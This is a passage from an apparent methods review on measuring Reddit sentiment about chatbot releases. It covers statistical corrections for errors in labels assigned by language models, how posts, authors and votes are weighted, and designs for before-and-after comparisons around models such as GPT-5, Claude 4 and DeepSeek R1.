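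The corrected figures are rough because the 150 posts were not a random sample. The team balanced them on the labels from its earlier, simpler prompt, so the mix of easy and hard posts may differ from the mix in the collection. The usual fix is to weight each post by how common its earlier label was in the collection, but the paper doesn't report those numbers. Balancing the sample also helped little, because many of the earlier labels were wrong. The readers found only 26 positive posts, and a random sample of 150 would have contained about 24 if the corrected share is right.

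The sample of checked posts is also small. The program was right about 22 of the 34 posts it labelled positive, or 65%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 79%. This uncertainty alone would put the corrected positive share anywhere between 12% and 18%. Including the uncertainty in all three columns gives margins of about five percentage points for the negative share, six for the neutral and four for the positive. The published 38% is outside its range, and the published 20% is at the edge of its own.

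Hand-labelling a sample corrects the total only if the team also applies what it learned to the other posts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines the common shortcut of replacing the program's labels with human ones only for the posts that people read. In the Delft study, this shortcut would have changed 27 labels out of 185,181.

### Steady errors shrink a change, and shifting errors create one

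It is tempting to ignore label errors when the aim is only to compare two months, on the grounds that the same program labelled both. This is partly right. The relevant formula needs two rates, which are easiest to follow with a single label. Sensitivity, *q₁*, is another name for recall, here the recall for negative posts. Specificity, *q₀*, is the share of all other posts that the program correctly does not call negative. If the true negative share is *θ*, the program will report

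p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this for language models that grade other models' answers, which is the same statistical problem. In the Delft sample, *q₁* for negative posts was 40/42, or 0.95, and *q₀* was 97/108, or 0.90. The formula becomes

p = 0.85 × θ + 0.10

When the true share of negative posts is 30%, the program reports 35.5%, and when it is 40%, the program reports 44%. A true rise of ten points is measured as 8.5 points, because the constant 0.10 cancels out but the factor 0.85 remains. For positive posts the factor is 0.75, so the measured change is a quarter too small. If the errors are steady, a study will get the direction of a change right but understate its size. The 10.3-point rise in negative posts that the Delft team measured after OpenAI released GPT-5 would correspond to a true rise of about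 12 points.

The errors may not be steady, though, because a release changes the mix of posts. A program may mistake questions such as "Is anyone else getting errors, or is it my connection?" for complaints more often than it does ordinary posts. Say that the true negative share stays at 30%, but the share of other posts that the program wrongly calls negative goes from 10% to 18%:

before: 0.95 × 30% + 0.10 × 70% = 35.5%

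after: 0.95 × 30% + 0.18 × 70% = 41.1%

The chart shows a rise of 5.6 points because the program's mistakes changed, even though nobody's opinion did. Many published changes around releases are no bigger than this. If the mistakes moved the other way, they could hide a real rise. Labeling more posts with the same program won't reveal the error, because it will mislabel them in the same way. To find it, the team needs people to label posts from both periods.

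### The Rogan-Gladen formula

Solving the equation above for *θ* gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

It is called the Rogan-Gladen formula, after the two people who published it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for labels from language models, with the two rates estimated from a set of examples that people have labelled. For the Delft study's negative posts it gives

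(0.38 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 33%

and for the positive ones about 14%. These differ by two points from the shares calculated earlier, because the methods make different assumptions. The earlier calculation supposed that a post the program calls negative is as likely to be truly negative in the collection as in the sample. The Rogan-Gladen formula supposes that a truly negative post is as likely to get the right label in both. With a random sample the two would agree closely. With a balanced one neither assumption is quite safe, and the gap of two points is a fair indication of how much that matters here.

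The divisor, *q₀* + *q₁* − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect program and 0 for one that guesses. When J is small, the correction magnifies errors in its inputs. With a J of 0.2, a two-point error in the program's share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that a corrected estimate can be further from the truth, on average, than the uncorrected one. The formula can also produce impossible results, such as a negative share when the program finds fewer cases than its false alarms alone should produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points, sets the answer to zero in such cases.

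Measuring the two error rates once and using them to correct every chatbot's figures saves a lot of reading, but it can make comparisons between chatbots wrong. Fiedler tested this shortcut with two language models that answered exam questions while a third model marked the answers. On biology questions, one marker had a J of 0.18 for the first model's answers and 0.53 for the second's. With shared error rates, the correction could rank the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. In his simulations, when J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction did worse than no correction.

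Chatbot forums could easily produce such a difference. Complaints on r/ClaudeAI are often technical accounts of failed coding sessions, while many on r/ChatGPT are about tone or refusals. A program may recognise one kind more reliably than the other. Fiedler advises researchers to report J for each group, and the difference between the two values, before anyone relies on a corrected comparison.

### Corrections that need only a random sample

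Two newer methods require people to label a random sample of the posts that the study counts, so researchers don't have to assume that error rates measured on other data also apply to those posts.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the program's share for the whole collection and subtract its average error in the hand-labelled sample, which they call the rectifier:

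corrected share = program's share in the collection − (program's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)

Take an invented study of 100,000 posts, of which the program calls 38% negative. People label 400 random posts and find 120 negative ones, or 30%. The program calls 148 of the same 400 posts negative, or 37%. The rectifier is seven points, so the corrected share is 31%. The error margin is

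± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the program's labels / N)

where *n* is the 400 posts that people read and *N* the 100,000 that they didn't. If the program wrongly called 34 of the 400 posts negative and missed six, the variance of its errors is about 0.095 and the margin is ±3.0 points. The 400 human labels alone, with no program, would have given a margin of ±4.5. To get down to ±3.0 by hand, people would have had to read about 870 posts. The program's labels are thus worth some 470 extra hand-labelled posts, even though they were seven points off.

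Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose design-based supervised learning, which gives every post a corrected value instead of correcting only the total:

corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here *g* is the predicted probability that people would call the post negative. A separate model, trained on the posts that people have read, computes it from the program's label and other facts about the post. *R* is 1 if people labelled the post and 0 if they didn't, *Y* is their label, and *π* is the post's chance of being in the sample.

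If people read 100 of 10,000 posts, *π* is 0.01. A post that nobody read keeps its prediction, say 0.8. If people read that post and found that it wasn't negative, its value would become 0.8 + 100 × (0 − 0.8), or −79.2. That value is meaningless as a label for one post, but the post stands in for a hundred others, so the average over all 10,000 comes out right. When every post has the same chance of selection and *g* is the program's own label, that average is exactly the corrected share from prediction-powered inference.

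With a value for every post, a team can run further analyses, such as testing whether posts became more negative after a release, controlling for forum and topic. The method doesn't require the program to be accurate, but every post must have had a chance of selection that is above zero and known to the team. A sample of hand-picked interesting examples doesn't meet this requirement.

Uncorrected labels give unreliable estimates, even when they look accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a program with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common various labels were in published sets of texts, with the help of 100 human labels for each set. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

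| Task | Program's accuracy | Program alone | 100 human labels alone | Both, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Naming an emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Spotting toxic language | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The correction helped most where the program was fairly good. With the poor program in the last row, it did hardly better than the 100 human labels. In the middle row, the uncorrected program came closest because its mistakes happened to cancel out. But nobody could have known that in advance, and its confidence intervals contained the truth only 67% of the time. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compares the two methods on four datasets, because there was little evidence on when either improves on a small set of expert labels.

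Prediction-powered inference is enough for most studies of chatbot opinion, because the result is a share and the calculation is short. Applying it separately to the periods before and after a release, with 400 hand-labelled posts in each, would give a margin of error of about ±4.3 points on the change, which is larger than many published changes.

### Counting posts, authors or votes

Even if every label is correct, a team still has to decide how much each person's opinion counts in the total. The Delft study counts every post once, so a person who writes nine posts counts nine times. In a hypothetical week on a forum, 60 people write 100 posts. Five of them write nine posts each, and 36 of those 45 posts are negative. The other 55 people write one post each, and 11 of those posts are negative.

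share of posts = (36 + 11) / 100 = 47%

share of authors = (5 × 0.8 + 55 × 0.2) / 60 = 25%

The second figure gives each author one vote and splits it according to how many of the author's posts were negative. Both figures are correct, since nearly half of the posts that week were complaints and a quarter of the people who posted were unhappy. A report on the mood of the forum should use the first figure, and a report on what users think should use the second. If a team publishes both, readers can infer from a large gap that a few people are doing much of the complaining or much of the praising. An archive normally gives the username with each post, so the second count takes almost no extra work.

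Weighting by votes has an obvious appeal, because many more people vote than write. A comment with 300 upvotes has presumably pleased more readers than one with two. But people also upvote jokes, useful links and good stories, and Reddit shows popular comments more prominently, which earns them still more votes. Votes are also very unevenly spread. If 99 comments have three upvotes each and one has 388, the one comment carries 57% of the total weight. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size,

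(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

which here is about 3. The hundred comments give as reliable a total as three equally weighted ones would. A team that wants to include votes could cap them or use their logarithm, and it should always report the unweighted share as well.

### The Claude Code and Codex dashboard

A dashboard from October 2025, which compared Reddit opinions of the programming tools Claude Code and Codex, shows how much the choice of weights can matter. Its developer, waprin, explains in *Lois & Clark* that the software searched r/ClaudeCode, r/codex and r/ChatGPTCoding for threads that mentioned both tools, then had a small Claude model read the comments. In the published results, 65% of comments favored Codex, or 79.9% when weighted by upvotes.

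Both figures come from the same comments, so the average comment in favour of Codex must have had about twice as many upvotes as the average comment in favour of Claude Code. Readers who voted without commenting may have liked Codex even more than the commenters did, or a few popular complaints about Claude Code's usage limits may account for most of the difference. The two percentages don't show which explanation is right, and a list of the ten comments with the most votes would probably have been more informative than either percentage.

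The software sorted comments into nine categories, including "equal" and separate ones for comments that praised or criticised only one of the tools. The share in favour of Codex also depends on how the dashboard counted these comments. Someone who complains about Claude Code without mentioning Codex, for example, has not said that Codex is better.

Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, raised other problems in a thread copied on frontpage. One pointed out that the dashboard left out r/ClaudeAI, a much larger forum where many posts are about Claude Code. Another found it hard to believe that the comments and upvotes on both tools weren't heavily astroturfed, or planted to look like the views of ordinary users. Planted votes would distort the 79.9% more than the 65%, because clicking an arrow takes far less effort than writing a comment.

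In March 2026, Quantum Jump Club wrote on the developers' site DEV that it had collected more than 500 Reddit comments from the same three forums. Its figures match the dashboard's (65.3% for Codex, 79.9% with upvotes, and four times as much discussion of Claude Code), so they almost certainly come from the same scrape. Quantum Jump Club gave Claude Code the remaining 34.7%, which would mean that nobody rated the tools equally. It also reasoned that four times the discussion meant four times the active users. That doesn't follow, since a product with annoying limits can generate many comments from relatively few people.

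The next copy was on a website about Codex, where *Codex CLI vs Claude Code* (2026) still accurately described the source on 26 March as "500+ Reddit comments analysed". Four days later, *Reddit Sentiment Monitor* (2026), a page on the same site compiled by an AI assistant, called it a "500+ Reddit dev survey" and headed the result "raw developer preference".

The word "survey" changes what the number means. A survey of 500 developers would mean that somebody chose 500 people, asked them all the same question and recorded one answer from each. Here nobody chose participants or asked them anything. Some of the comments may have come from the same person, and the number of people is unclear. By then the figures were also five months old, and both companies had released new versions. Anyone who sees a striking percentage for developers' opinions should follow the links back to the original page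 and check whether it counted people, comments or votes.

### Net scores and the neutral share

Many dashboards reduce opinion to one number, the positive share minus the negative share. For the Delft study this net score is 20 − 38, or −18. A forum with 41% positive posts, 59% negative and none neutral also scores −18, and so does one with 1% positive, 19% negative and 80% neutral. The score is the same even though opinion is divided in the first forum and most posts in the second express none.

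Changes in the score are just as ambiguous. After xAI released its Grok 3 model, Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the share of positive posts rose by 4.2 points and the share of negative posts by 8.0 points, while the neutral share fell by twelve points. The release had divided people, but the net score fell by 3.8 points, which looks like mild disappointment. Dividing positive by negative posts, as O'Connor and colleagues did with tweets, also hides the neutral share.

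The net score is also less certain than the shares it is calculated from. For 400 posts with the Delft shares, the margin of error is ±4.8 points on the negative share and ±7.3 points on the net score. A chart of all three shares avoids both problems and takes up little more room.

### Error margins

The usual formula for a margin of error gives ±0.2 points for a negative share of 38% among 185,181 posts, but it covers only chance variation in which posts were written. The correction moved the share by seven points, and the corrected figure has a margin of about ±5 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty arises because people labelled only 150 posts, so another afternoon of hand-labelling would improve the result more than collecting another hundred thousand posts.

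Chance matters more in small collections. The Delft team's weekly charts for Meta, xAI and DeepSeek include every week with at least ten posts. In a week with only ten, one post moves the line by ten percentage points, and the margin of error on a share of 38% is about ±30 points. Spikes in weeks with few posts are therefore mostly noise. Grouping the posts by month, or showing the margin of error as a shaded band, would make this clear.

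The usual formula also assumes that posts are independent. Rahimzadeh and colleagues note that their posts aren't, because the same users post repeatedly and discussion comes in bursts. In the invented week with 60 authors, the formula gives a margin of about ±10 points for the 47% share. Treating each author's posts as a group widens the margin to about ±15 points.

A cluster bootstrap accounts for groups of related posts, such as those by one author, without much mathematics. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses one for points that reviewers made about 82 papers. The computer draws 82 papers at random from the 82, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this 10,000 times, each time also varying the program's sensitivity and specificity within the uncertainty due to the size of the hand-labelled sample. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results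 is the error margin. A forum study can do the same with authors in place of papers, or with whole threads if it collects comments, since replies in a thread influence one another. The resulting margin accounts for both prolific authors and the program's mistakes, and will usually be several times wider than the standard formula's.

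## Tracking opinion around model releases

The share of negative posts in a single month is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for that forum. Comparing two periods avoids this problem, and a model release is a convenient dividing line because the chatbot changes on a known date. If posts become more negative in the following weeks, the new model may be the reason. Researchers can measure the change fairly precisely, but showing that the release caused it is much harder.

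### How a before-and-after comparison works

Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared posts before and after each of the 35 releases in their study. They took two equal periods, or release windows, the first ending the day before the release and the second starting on the day itself. They kept only posts that had some text and named a single model, then subtracted the earlier share from the later one:

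change in negative share = negative posts after / all posts after − negative posts before / all posts before

A short window around a release contains few posts, and a long one includes unrelated events. For each company, the team set the window to the shortest gap between two of its releases, so that it wouldn't run past a neighbouring release. For OpenAI they used the second-shortest gap, because GPT-4.1 and o3 came out three days apart. This gave 25 days on each side of a release for DeepSeek, 46 for OpenAI, 55 for Anthropic, 64 for Meta, 104 for Google and 131 for xAI.

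Window length affects the result. Suppose the negative share jumps by 20 points for one week after a release and then returns to normal. If people post at a steady rate, the 46-day window for OpenAI would show a rise of 20 × 7/46 = 3.0 points, while the 104-day window for Google would show a rise of 1.3 points, less than half as much.

People don't post at a steady rate, though. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, counted 4,898 posts in the week after GPT-5 came out, about 700 a day compared with the usual 125. If the bad week in the example has five times the normal number of posts, it supplies 35 of every 74 posts in the 46-day window, and the measured rise becomes 20 × 35/74 = 9.5 points. Averaging the daily shares instead of pooling the posts brings it back to 3.0. Reporting both figures lets readers see whether a rise lasted or came from a few days of heavy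 posting.

### When one release's "after" is the next one's "before"

The Delft rule stops a window from running past the next release, but the windows of two neighbouring releases can still share posts. Exactly 55 days separate Claude 4.1 and Claude 4.5, so the 2,695 posts the study counts after the first release are the same ones it counts before the second. Negative posts were unusually common in those eight weeks, so the study shows the negative share rising 6.4 points after Claude 4.1 and falling 7.7 points after Claude 4.5. Eight bad weeks would have produced both figures whatever caused them, so the figures don't establish that a bad model was followed by a good one. After Claude 4.5, the negative share was only 1.3 points lower than it had been before Claude 4.1.

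Each of the six companies has a pair of releases like this. The windows for GPT-4.1 and o3 overlap even more and contain nearly the same posts, so the study more or less measured the same change twice.

Releases have become much more frequent since the Delft data ended. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code, lists a dozen Claude releases between February and October 2026, three of them in September. A 55-day window around any of these would contain several others, and the Delft rule would shorten it to two weeks at most. Nobody seems to have repeated the Delft comparison for the 2026 releases. A team repeating it could treat a cluster of releases as one event, or drop the windows and mark the releases on a weekly chart.

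### Whether a change is larger than chance

Two samples of posts rarely contain exactly the same shares, even if nothing has changed. Rahimzadeh and colleagues therefore ran a chi-squared test for each release. It compares the numbers of positive, neutral and negative posts in the two windows with the numbers to expect if both windows had the same mix. The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work. They then tested the positive and negative shares separately:

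z = change in share / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

*p* is the share of negative posts in both windows combined, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of posts before and after the release. By convention, a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant. GPT-5 had 7,588 posts before and 9,106 after. If about 40% of them were negative, the divisor is 0.76 percentage points, and the measured rise of 10.3 points gives a *z* above 13.

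Seventeen of the 35 releases showed a significant shift, compared with about two expected by chance. Significance depends heavily on the number of posts. A 1.5-point rise in positive posts after GPT-4.1 was significant, while a 9.2-point fall in negative posts after Claude 3 was not, because the study had only 88 posts from before Claude 3. The test also assumes that posts are independent and labels are correct.

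The test can show that a change accompanied a release, but its main limitation is that it can't show that the release caused it. A very small p-value for GPT-5 means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the change in the mix of posts in August 2025. But an outage, a price rise or an influx of new members in the same weeks could have produced the same p-value.

### The long trends

The Delft team also tracked weekly sentiment shares over the whole study period. For OpenAI's models, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the neutral share fell from 45% to 33% and the positive share hardly changed. Google's models followed the same pattern less steeply. For Anthropic's models, the negative share instead fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, while the positive share rose from about 20% to 35%, overtaking the negative share in October 2025.

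The team calculated the slope between every pair of weeks and took the median (the Theil–Sen estimator), so that a few extreme weeks wouldn't decide the result. By this estimate, OpenAI's negative share rose 18.8 points over the period, in line with the difference between the first and last figures. Anthropic's fell 14 points, well short of the 22-point drop from 49% to 27%. The early Anthropic figure is unreliable because the study has only about eleven Anthropic posts a week in the 55 days before Claude 3 was released in March 2024, so a single post moves the weekly share by nine points. Anthropic's negative share clearly fell, but 14 points is probably a better estimate of the drop than 22.

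OpenAI's releases don't explain the long rise in its negative share. After six of the eight releases that followed ChatGPT's launch, the negative share was slightly lower than before. On average it fell by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Most of the rise must have come between releases, for instance in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Users may have come to like ChatGPT less in those months, or they may have changed what they posted about. Dai and colleagues examined 5,568 requests for help on r/ChatGPT. The share asking how to use the product or wanting guidance fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share saying that it wasn't working as expected grew from 17% to 32%. Under the Delft rules, the first kind of request is neutral and the second usually negative. The negative share could therefore rise even if the average user were just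 as satisfied, since people who know how to use ChatGPT and have no complaint have little reason to post.

### Changes around six releases

The table gives the changes in percentage points for the releases that the team analysed most closely.

| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,264 | 3,879 | −1.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
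| GPT-5.1 | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| Claude 4 | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Grok 3 | 331 | 1,839 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

All the shifts except GPT-4o's are statistically significant, although for Grok 3 only the rise in negative posts is significant on its own. Claude 4 had the best result in the study. About half of the fall in its share of negative posts was matched by a rise in neutral posts rather than positive ones, so much of the improvement was a decline in complaints.

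The number of posts also changed a great deal for four of the six releases. When it grows fivefold or twentyfold, the people posting can't all be the same as before.

### DeepSeek R1 and its new crowd

DeepSeek R1 has the largest change in the table and the least evidence behind it. With 119 posts, the margin of error on a share near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 119) = 0.090

or about nine points. The 2,253 later posts add very little to this, so the true rise in the negative share could be anywhere from about 7 to 25 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole rise, but the figure of 16 is a rough one.

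Then there is the question of who was posting. Before R1 came out in January 2025, few people outside specialist circles followed DeepSeek, and those 119 posts come from the weeks just after an earlier DeepSeek model, V3. If the people who wrote them had kept posting at the same rate, they would have written about 5% of the later posts. Suppose that 30% of their posts were negative both before and after, and that 47% of the newcomers' posts were negative. The overall share after the release would be

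0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 47% ≈ 46%

This 16-point rise occurred without anyone changing their mind, because the two periods contain the opinions of different groups. The later group included many people who had just read about R1 in the news and couldn't log in. The rise is still some evidence of how R1's wider audience received it, but it doesn't show that people who already used DeepSeek's models came to like them less.

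Such turnover is normal, though usually smaller. Dai and colleagues found that first-time posters write about half of each day's posts on r/ChatGPT.

### Finding out what people were writing about

Sentiment labels show that people were unhappy but not what they were unhappy about. A researcher can read a few hundred posts and list the complaints. For larger collections, researchers have mostly used topic models, which are programs that sort texts by subject without a predefined list.

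The classic topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each post as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. The researcher chooses the number of topics, and the program first assigns every word in every post to one at random. It then goes through the words repeatedly, moving each one towards topics that are already common in that post and that already contain the same word elsewhere. Words that tend to occur together gradually end up in the same topic. The output is a set of word lists such as "limit, message, hours, plan, pay", and the researcher has to decide what each list means. LDA ignores word order, so it treats "Claude beats ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT beats Claude" as the same.

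BERTopic, a newer method, uses a language model to turn each whole post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program shortens these lists, groups posts with similar lists, and sets aside those that fit nowhere. It then picks out the words that are much more common in each group than in the others. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) applied BERTopic to 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people with AI companions. They tried many settings, kept the 20 that left the fewest posts ungrouped, and inspected the results by hand. GPT-5 mini then wrote a title for each topic, which the team checked. Reactions to model changes and ways of coping with them made up a third of the discussion.

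A topic about GPT-5 may still contain both praise and complaints. Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Induction*, designed a method called LLooM to produce more specific themes. In their example, a topic model finds "feminist, feminism", while LLooM finds "Criticism of Feminism". It works in five steps, with a large language model doing most of the work:

1. The model copies out the relevant passages of each post.
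2. It summarises them in short bullet points.
3. A clustering program groups similar bullet points.
4. For each group, the model writes a name of two to four words and a yes-or-no question that decides whether a post belongs.
5. The model applies the question to each post and answers on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

The main advantage of defining a theme with a question is that anyone can read a post and check whether it fits. The Delft theme "Forced Upgrade Frustration", for instance, covers posts that complain about having to use a newer model or losing the choice of an older one. With an LDA word list, nobody can say exactly what would count as a mistake.

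Numerical comparisons of the methods are less helpful. *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which LDA's topics scored higher on coherence, while language models gave more stable scores. Coherence measures how often a topic's main words occur together, which is also how LDA groups words, so a high score doesn't make its topics more useful. However, LDA needs much less computation than a language model. The Delft team's model had to make 4.6 million judgements about whether a post fitted a theme.

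### The themes behind the shifts

Rahimzadeh and colleagues used LLooM to identify themes in how users perceive and use language models. They merged duplicates to reduce the initial 4,979 themes to 236, then measured how much the share of posts with each theme changed at each release. Finally, they read 20 random posts from each of the themes that changed most.

| Release | Themes that rose most | Themes that fell most |
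|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Expectation Gap +19.4, Diverse Use Cases +9.3 | Productivity Assistant −11.7 |
| GPT-5 | Performance Decline Perception +9.3, Hype vs Performance Disappointment +8.8 | Personal Companion −4.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | Technical Frustrations +4.5 | Perceived Limitations & Censorship −10.6, Trust & Reliability −10.5 |
| Claude 4 | Integration & Automation +6.2, Coding Productivity +5.6 | Productivity Assistant −7.9 |
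| DeepSeek R1 | Feature Expectation Gap +14.9, Model Comparison & Evaluation +11.2 | Productivity & Creative Assistant −10.1 |

Sentiment alone isn't enough to track opinion around a model release. When GPT-4o came out, the shares of positive and negative sentiment barely changed, but the subject of discussion changed more than at any other release. OpenAI had demonstrated a model that could talk in real time and see through a phone's camera, and for weeks users asked why they couldn't use those features.

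After GPT-5's release, people complained about broken writing and coding routines and about losing GPT-4o. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Dai and colleagues found some emotional attachment to ChatGPT in at least 30% of the complaints about GPT-5 in the first week. They used a different method, a sparse autoencoder, which learned 128 recurring features of the posts and described each post by a few of them. After GPT-5.1, sentiment improved mainly because these complaints became rarer. Praise for Claude 4 was mostly about programming. Claude Code became generally available with the same release, so posts about the model are hard to separate from posts about the tool.

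Many of the complaints about DeepSeek R1 concerned errors and downtime, which are problems of an overloaded service. Posts comparing R1 with other models contained the most praise, for both its ability and its price. Other users objected that it refused to answer politically sensitive questions.

The percentages are less reliable than these descriptions. To save computing time, the team divided the posts into 365 batches and checked each post only against the themes that LLooM had found in its own batch, on average about 13 of the 236. "Diverse Use Cases" covers posts that describe a specific task the poster uses ChatGPT for. Fewer than five of the 2,264 posts before GPT-4o were assigned this theme, compared with about 9% afterwards. People had been describing such tasks since 2022, so the theme was probably missing from the earlier batches' lists. The two coding themes that rose after Claude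 4 also started from zero, and part of their rise may come from posts that an earlier batch would have counted under "Productivity Assistant".

To check this, a team could draw a thousand posts from each window and have the model apply the same full list of themes to all of them. The team should merge near-duplicate themes first. The Delft list still contains "Expectation Gap", "Feature Expectation Gap" and "Expectation Mismatch" as separate themes, so a complaint that moves from one to another looks like two changes.

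### What else happened in those weeks

Claude 4.1, released on 5 August 2025, is the clearest case of a release that users may have blamed for problems with other causes. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a bug introduced that day degraded some answers from a different model, Sonnet 4. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August, and a change on 29 August exposed many more users to the problems. Among the Delft themes, posts saying that performance had declined rose the most for this release.

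Anthropic also announced weekly usage limits about two weeks before the release and introduced them about three weeks after it. The share of posts about prices and limits fell from 12.2% to 6.1%, but the team's reading of the posts suggests that people who had worried about the limits were now running into them while working, so their posts came under other themes, such as inconsistent behaviour.

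Longer windows include more of these events. During the 104 days after Gemini 2.5 was released, Google replaced the model (in May 2025), held its annual developer conference and changed the free service. For GPT-5, the time of year is a possible explanation, because the first window fell in the summer holidays and the second ran into the new school year. Moderators can also move many complaints into a single thread, where a study of posts would miss them.

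Sometimes opinion falls without a new model. In spring 2026, programmers complained for weeks that Claude had got worse. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) linked the complaints to a lower default setting for how much effort the model makes. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) also mentioned habituation, in which users' expectations rise and flaws become more noticeable. Anthropic then published an explanation that, according to Willison's (2026) summary, blamed three problems in Claude Code and not the models. One was a bug that, from 26 March, cleared the record of Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn of some sessions, which made it seem forgetful. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had fixed the faults. Users were also complaining about changes they regarded as hidden price rises.

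Forum users were right that something was wrong. But Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February and Opus 4.7 in April, so a before-and-after comparison would probably have attributed many of the complaints to Opus 4.6 and their end to Opus 4.7.

### Better designs

Researchers can improve the comparison by allowing for the existing trend. In an interrupted time series, they fit a line to the data before the event and estimate both a sudden jump and a change in the line's slope. The correction is small for the Delft releases. OpenAI's long trend would account for about 0.8 points of the 10.3-point rise in negative share between the 46-day windows before and after GPT-5's release. Anthropic's would account for about one point of the 10.5-point rise for Claude 4.

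The method can also find changes that comparing averages can hide. Lee and colleagues used it on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and found only a small jump in tone when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, but tone had been slowly improving before the release and slowly declined afterward. Their sampling may have contributed to this reversal. They started from Reddit's lists of the highest-scoring and newest posts, then collected more posts and comments from the users they found, so ordinary posts from the months before the release may be under-represented.

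A second improvement is a comparison forum, which the release shouldn't affect. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, studied 19 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when a company withdrew or altered a chatbot that people used for companionship. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from the chatbots' forums, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it, and added r/movies, r/mentalhealth and r/alexa for comparison. In simplified form, their model is

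expected level = baseline + existing trend + effect of general changes seen on the comparison forums + jump + change in trend since the event

Just after an average event, the odds of a message expressing anxiety rose by 10% and the odds of it expressing stress rose by 6%. Stress then eased slowly. These averages probably overstate the effect of an ordinary product change, because the team required documented user complaints before including most events.

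Suppose the share of negative posts on r/ChatGPT rises from 35% to 45% after a release, while on a forum for other software it rises from 35% to 38%. Subtracting the second rise from the first attributes seven points to the release. A rival chatbot's forum makes a poor comparison because disappointed users may move there and complain.

Forums can follow different trends for reasons unrelated to a model release, and Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) show how to check for this in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. After ChatGPT appeared, posts on forums for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18% compared with hobby forums (p = 0.002). But when the researchers repeated the calculation at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, the average fall was almost exactly the same, so the decline had begun years earlier. They also compared the same calendar months in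 successive years, which would deal with the school-holiday problem for GPT-5.

Sentiment researchers can also use this test by picking several dozen dates with no release nearby, calculating the change in the negative share at each, and counting how often it is at least as large as the change they want to report. The long gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o has many such dates, but there are hardly any for Anthropic in 2026.

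It also helps to plot basic properties of the posts, such as their length and the share that are questions. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) reanalyses an apparent change in the language of political forums after ChatGPT's launch. The original measure tracked the average length of comments, and the corrected one showed no lasting shift at that date.

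Following the same people across a release would most directly account for changes in who is posting. Suppose 40% of posts are negative before a release and 50% afterwards, and half of the later posts come from people who had also posted before. If the negative share of those people's posts rose only four points, to 44%, and 56% of newcomers' posts are negative, the other six points of the overall rise come from the newcomers.

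Few authors post often enough to be compared before and after a release. The 137,154 posts in the r/ChatGPT study came from 89,346 people, and only about one in five of them posted more than once. To find enough people who wrote both before and after a release, a team would probably have to include comments, which are far more numerous. Even then, people who post again just after a release may do so because it annoyed them, so the change among returning authors is likely to overstate the change among users who said nothing.

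## What published studies have found, and why they differ

Published studies put the share of positive posts about AI between 20% and 65%. Some cover the same website in the same months but disagree about whether praise or complaint is more common. Differences between groups of users explain part of the variation, but much of it comes from which posts the researchers chose and how they labelled them.

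Sentiment studies of online forums are a small part of the research on attitudes to AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 works. Nearly 60% used surveys and only 4.4%, or about eleven, used social media data.

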